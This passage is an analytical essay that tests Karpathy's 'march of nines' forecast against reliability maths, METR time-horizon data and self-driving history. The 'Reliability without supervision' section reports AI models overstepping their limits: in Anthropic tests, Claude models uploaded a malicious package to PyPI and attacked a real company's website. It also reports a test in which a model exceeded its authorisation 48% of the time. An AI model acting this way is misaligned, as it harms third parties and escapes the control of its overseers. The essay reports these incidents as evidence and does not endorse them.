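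The estimate depends heavily on the unit of success. If the demo succeeds on 90% of miles instead of 90% of trips, it fails every 10 miles instead of about every 100, so it needs 4.6 more nines to match a human, which would take about 8 to 12 years. The estimate also depends on the target. Electrek's *Two former Tesla self-driving leaders are telling a different story* put the requirement for Levels 4 and 5 at 99.9999999%, or nine nines. On 10-mile trips, that is one failure in ten billion miles, 25,000 times better than Patel's human driver.

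An agent's reliability can be measured per step or per whole task. If any mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 20-step task about 82% of the time and a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. An agent that can notice and undo its mistakes will do much better.

It is also unclear whether c stays constant. Each nine makes failures ten times rarer, so a fleet has to drive ten times as far to find the same number of them. That should make each nine take more work than the last, unless the fleet grows or engineers learn to do more with fewer examples. A better method can also reduce the work per nine. Karpathy's only evidence that these effects cancel out was his impression from Tesla.

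Finally, the formula measures work, not time. At a steady half a nine per year, 3.6 nines take about seven years. If the amount of work done doubles every year, engineers gain half a nine in the first year, one in the second and two in the third, so they are almost finished after three years even though each nine still takes the same amount of work. The analogy with Tesla is weakest here, because far more people and money were going into language models in 2025 than had ever gone into Autopilot. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, considered the pace of progress one of his main disagreements with Karpathy. He argued that AI was already speeding up AI research, so it was "rather crazy" to expect the next ten years to resemble the last ten.

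### Counting Tesla's nines

Karpathy was unsure how many nines Tesla had gained, saying "maybe three nines or two nines" and then "I don't know what it is". Both figures are higher than the public data suggest. Tesla started from about 10 miles per intervention in 2017, so two nines would have meant 1,000 miles by the time he left in 2022, and three would have meant 10,000. Owners' reports suggest a gain of only about 1.5 nines by July 2025. At that pace, the 3.6 nines in the example would take around 19 years.

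The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different roads and different kinds of intervention. Tesla may well have gained two or three nines on the driving its cars could do in 2017, then lost some when it moved on to city streets. If so, Karpathy's count could be right but would poorly predict when the product will be finished, because the job grew while the team was working on it. The same could happen with agents, since people who trust an agent with small tasks will start giving it bigger ones.

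Electrek saw support for Karpathy in the data, saying that interventions fell significantly under his leadership and that progress had been "much less evident since". It attributed this to the greater statistical effect of early nines. That is true of failures per trip, since the second nine prevents nine failures in every hundred trips and the third prevents fewer than one. But miles between interventions should grow tenfold with every nine, early or late. If that number starts growing more slowly, either the team is doing less work or each nine takes more work than before.

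### Patel's objections

Patel doubted that driving was a good model for knowledge work. He first said that people often explain self-driving's slow progress by the fact that a mistake can kill someone, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it also had to go seven years without a mistake. Karpathy answered that production code is just as demanding, because a single error can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He called the possible harm "almost unbounded". Patel added that an agent writes code constantly, so it would get through seven years' worth of human work much sooner. Karpathy also thought software was harder in some ways, because driving is only one of the thousands of things people do.

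He did exempt "vibe coding", his name for letting AI write casual software while the user barely looks at the code. The exemption also fits a great deal of knowledge work, because people check drafts, analyses and prototypes before they can do any harm, and programmers can test production code before releasing it. Nobody can check a self-driving car's decisions before it acts on them. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that in physical AI "there is no click reboot or reload or refresh". The march of nines is therefore most convincing for work where mistakes are both serious and hard to catch in time, and is little help in predicting when agents will be useful for other work.

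Patel next objected that language models already provide **general abilities** that self-driving teams spent years developing, such as basic perception and enough common sense to handle unfamiliar situations. With those problems solved, he suggested, putting AI to work in a new field might be like taking a modern self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy replied that he didn't know "how much we're getting for free", and that language models were still fallible and had many gaps. But he agreed that they were more general, and said that a special-purpose system like a self-driving car may even be harder to build because it does not emerge from a larger general one.

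This is probably Patel's best objection. Karpathy's own explanation of the 2016 failure was that agents came before the language models they needed, and by 2025 those models existed. Mowshowitz argued that new abilities tend to follow quickly once the groundwork is there. Thirumalai, however, told Axios that better AI is not enough to deploy cars safely at scale, since even the best models "still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, because some of its competitors rely on a single end-to-end network.

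The other two objections were about latency (how quickly a system must respond) and the cost of copies. A car has to react at once, which limits the size of its network. Patel guessed that the network had tens of millions of parameters, the numbers it learns in training, whereas a model doing office work can be far larger and respond more slowly. Karpathy thought this "roughly right", but expected that serving agents to huge numbers of people would bring its own limits on speed. Patel also pointed out that another session with a language model costs very little, while another robotaxi means building another car. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", and expected much faster adoption as a result.

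That is a big concession about how fast agents will spread once they work, but it doesn't make them reliable any sooner. Karpathy also listed nontechnical obstacles, such as law, insurance and public opinion. He asked what the equivalent for agents would be of putting a cone on a Waymo, a prank that stops the car.

### An unfinished comparison

When Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy objected that it was "not even near done". He defined "done" as self-driving at such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence. He traced the start of self-driving to a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. He said Waymo had very few cars and was not yet making money on them.

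He also said that driverless cars are "a little bit deceiving", because people in remote operations centres help them. He thought the companies had only moved the human out of sight. He suspected that Waymo avoided parts of the city with a poor signal, but admitted that he knew nothing about its system and was "just making stuff up". Waymo's cars in California now request remote help about once every 200 miles. At city speeds that is many hours of driving, so one person can look after many cars and most of the labour is gone. His description of the deployments as "pretty minimal" is also out of date, since Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026.

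By his strict standard, self-driving was still unfinished 12 years after the perfect ride and 39 years after the truck. If agents followed the same path and had to meet an equally strict standard, they would take much longer than the decade he forecast. If the standard is instead a paid service with nobody at the wheel, Waymo had met it years before the interview. The history of self-driving can support a wide range of timelines, depending on the starting date and what counts as finished.

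### Other responses

Fortune (2025) reported the interview as a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and said it "sent shockwaves through the tech world". Karpathy defines AGI as AI that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He had been asked about agents, but an agent that could replace any employee would nearly meet that definition.

Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before. He decided that he and Karpathy meant different things by "agent". To Willison, an agent is a model that runs tools in a loop until it reaches a goal, and coding agents that did this very well were "here already". He agreed that agents able to replace a person and learn on the job would not arrive in 2025, so apart from the definition, he and Karpathy disagreed little about that year.

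Mowshowitz also disagreed with Karpathy's forecast. He wrote that a decade "seems like an eternity" unless Karpathy's agent was essentially AGI, in which case the forecast was slow but "less crazy". He thought developers could quickly fix many of the shortcomings Karpathy had listed, particularly in computer use. He was also more impressed than Karpathy by self-driving, writing that "Waymo works great, and the economics will get there."

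After the interview, Karpathy wrote that his timelines were "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with what people said at AI parties in San Francisco, but still optimistic compared with those of AI sceptics. Mowshowitz divided Karpathy's ten years by five to ten and concluded that people at those parties expected AGI in one or two years. Most people Mowshowitz followed expected it in four to ten years, which put Karpathy at the slow end of that range. Many who welcomed his forecast as realistic overlooked how soon ten years is.

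One reader who agreed with Karpathy was more pessimistic than he was, arguing that if AI still struggles with driving, which is routine and repetitive, then science, management and journalism must be further off. This assumes that the jobs people find harder are also harder for machines. Karpathy's remark about bits is a good reason to doubt that. Scientists and journalists do much of their work on computers, where an agent can try again and somebody can check the result, while a car gets only one attempt at each turn, even on an easy drive.

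## How the forecast about agents has fared since October 2025

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within two months of the interview. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left the rest to agents, and in December the proportions reversed, according to notes he published in January 2026. He called it the biggest change to how he worked in roughly two decades of programming. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* quotes the notes at length. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* quotes his December description of agents as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

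Karpathy's January notes also criticized the agents. He said they no longer made simple syntax errors but made the conceptual mistakes of a hasty junior developer. They built on wrong assumptions without checking them, seldom asked for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised anyone whose code mattered to "watch them like a hawk". For him, the main benefit was less about working faster than about being able to take on projects that hadn't been worth the effort before.

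In late February Karpathy went further, writing that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. His example was a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a description in plain English. He said it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* quotes his list of what people still had to supply: "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight, iteration, and hints and ideas".

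The Decoder called his change of mind a reversal, which is fair for coding. But the posts it quotes are about programming and don't mention his forecast of a decade, so it is unclear whether he still expects agents to take that long. His standard in October was an employee or intern one would hire, and an employee who needed someone else's judgement and constant oversight would not meet it. He could therefore have changed his mind about coding and still expected agents to take a decade.

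In spring 2026 Karpathy said AI would first automate work whose results a computer can check, because developers can use the checks to train a model by trial and error. He thought almost everything could eventually be checked, though some things less easily than others, according to a summary of his talk for the investment firm Sequoia by the software company MindStudio. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, quotes him as saying "you can't outsource your understanding" and that he was becoming the bottleneck in directing his own agents. By this reasoning, how soon AI automates an occupation depends on how easily its output can be checked, a factor the march of nines leaves out.

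In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic, which makes Claude, to work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He now has a professional stake in whether agents succeed, which is a reason to give his opinions since then less weight. The job is unlikely to explain his change of mind, which came five months earlier.

### Coding agents that do real work

The best-known measure of agents' progress is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent completes with a given probability. GPT-5, released two months before Karpathy's forecast, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

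In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50% success on tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year already looked much too cautious. She also warned that METR had few tasks that long, which left a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR added longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relayed METR's finding that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

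If that week is a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, it is about 17 times as long as GPT-5's. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

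METR's tasks are tidier than most work, so evidence from companies that use agents is a useful check. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, in November, reported more mixed results. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, so OpenAI evidently finds them useful despite the failures.

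A success rate of 46% puts OpenAI's 50% horizon on its own work at roughly two to four hours, less than a tenth of the working-week horizon on METR's tasks. The gap is at least as wide at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the companies' internal data to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is harsh on METR, because Naam converted scores on a different capability index into time horizons, and some tasks that staff give agents may be impossible. People also tend to give better agents harder work, which keeps the success rate down.

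Even by Naam's figures, coding agents do a lot of real work, and they became good enough for Karpathy himself within two months of his forecast. If he meant his forecast of a decade to include them, it was far too long.

### Agents as employees

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested Karpathy's October standard almost directly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and judged the models as one would judge staff. None of the six met the standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's capability index.

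METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations for its own use. It scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving quickly. Faisal reports that METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar".

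Part of the difficulty is context. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about the project beyond the instructions. Someone who has worked there for two years knows why the last attempt failed and whom to ask. METR adds that most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score, and that agents do worse on messy tasks.

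AI agents that can work like an employee, as Karpathy described, do not yet exist. This is weak evidence for his forecast, which runs to 2035, because even people who expected such agents in four years would not have expected them by now. Both tests also took place inside organisations that study AI, so they provide little evidence of how well agents do accounting or legal work.

### Reliability without supervision

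An agent that nobody checks has to be right every time, but ordinary benchmarks usually measure whether a model is right once. The difference can be large even when errors are rare. If a model is right 97% of the time on a single try and its errors are independent, it will be right five times in a row only about 86% of the time. In Karpathy's terms, that is a drop from about one and a half nines to less than one.

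Unreliable agents can attack real systems. In tests that Anthropic reported between July and September 2026, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had connected it to the internet by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The testers' mistake does not fully excuse the models. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still attacked. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow, since the models kept to the assigned exercise and sometimes tried to stop it.

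Newer models may be better behaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, designed after an earlier incident, of whether a model will exceed its authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the number of nines a perfect score can establish depends on the number of trials. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

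### How long a nine takes

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple link between task length and reliability in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025). If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, its chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon, T50, is the half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it has to get through both hours.

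The longest task it can complete with probability p is

T(p) = T50 × ln p / ln 0.5

By the formula, tasks that an agent completes 99% of the time are about 1/69 as long as those it completes 50% of the time. At 99.9% they are about 1/690 as long, and each further nine divides the length by ten again. T50 has to double about 3.3 times to make up a factor of ten. METR's doubling time was seven months when Ord wrote, so each nine took about two years. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, each nine takes about one year.

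Ord's model therefore leads to something close to the march of nines. If each doubling takes the same time, so does each nine. Karpathy's claim was about work, however. If companies put more work into each doubling than into the one before, each nine also takes more work than the last, even though it takes the same time.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task, and found that it fell for every model tested. An agent that has survived the first part of a task is less likely to fail in the next. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted the result. The new formula is

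T(p) = T50 × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

where k = 1 gives the constant rate. For AI agents k is about 0.6, and for people about 0.37. A lower k helps on very long tasks but hurts on short ones, where more of the failures now fall. With k at 0.6, each nine costs about 5.5 doublings, or 20 months at the current pace.

The table shows the results of both formulas for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The waiting times are based on the assumption that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months at every level of reliability.

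| Success rate | Longest task now, constant rate | Wait for 40-hour tasks, constant rate | Longest task now, falling rate | Wait for 40-hour tasks, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 hours | 10 months | 1.7 hours | 16 months |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 22 months | 2 minutes | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 34 months | 3 seconds | 57 months |

The bottom row is too uncertain to take literally. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Hamilton's curve fits the existing data about as well as METR's, but Ord calculates that it gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Hamilton estimated that distinguishing such curves at very low failure rates would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Fithian (2026) had 228 for *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes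 are almost equally hard for AI, so doublings of the horizon represent different amounts of progress, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The constant rate also fits badly at 80%, where there are measurements. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, while a k of 0.6 predicts about a seventh. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at 14.5 hours for 50% and 63 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about 14 to 1. OpenAI's internal figures have a similar ratio. GPT-5's ratio had been between 5 and 6 to 1, so reliability may be improving more slowly than the 50% horizon, although METR has found similar long-run trends at both levels.

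Agents' failures are also less random than Ord's model implies. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks an agent can do will find it far more reliable than its average success rate suggests.

### Was driving the wrong comparison?

The case against Karpathy's analogy is that software can be tested, retried and copied. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and a test catches every failure. If ten copies try independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in 1,024. The system then reaches three nines, or 99.9% reliability, with ten times the computation and no further research. A car cannot try a turn ten times and keep the best result. This difference would explain why agents improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where computers can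 check the answers, and it agrees with what Karpathy was saying by spring 2026.

But retrying would have raised GPT-5's success rate on those tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours only to about two thirds, because it failed the remaining third every time. Tests also miss some of the conceptual errors Karpathy described in January. And an agent with live internet access is more like a car, because it can act before anyone has tested its work, as Mythos 5 did when it uploaded its package to PyPI.

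Karpathy's defenders can rightly say that the later nines are still to come. Agents still need oversight, and nobody has shown that they are reliable enough to work without it on anything important. His exemption for vibe coding is a weaker defense, because he made it for casual software and OpenAI's research code is not casual. Agents can work on such code because people direct them and check the results. Karpathy had recommended this arrangement in June 2025, when he told developers to build products with partial autonomy, and that advice was a better guide to 2026 than the march of nines.

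The constant-rate formula projects 99.9% success on week-long tasks in 2029, and the falling-rate formula projects it in 2031. For 99.999% success, the dates are 2031 and late 2034. Karpathy's estimate of ten years is about right only for the 99.999% target under the falling-rate formula. If the doubling time stays near 3.6 months, ten years will be too long for most work that a computer can check. METR has too few tasks that depend on judgement to project a date for that kind of work.
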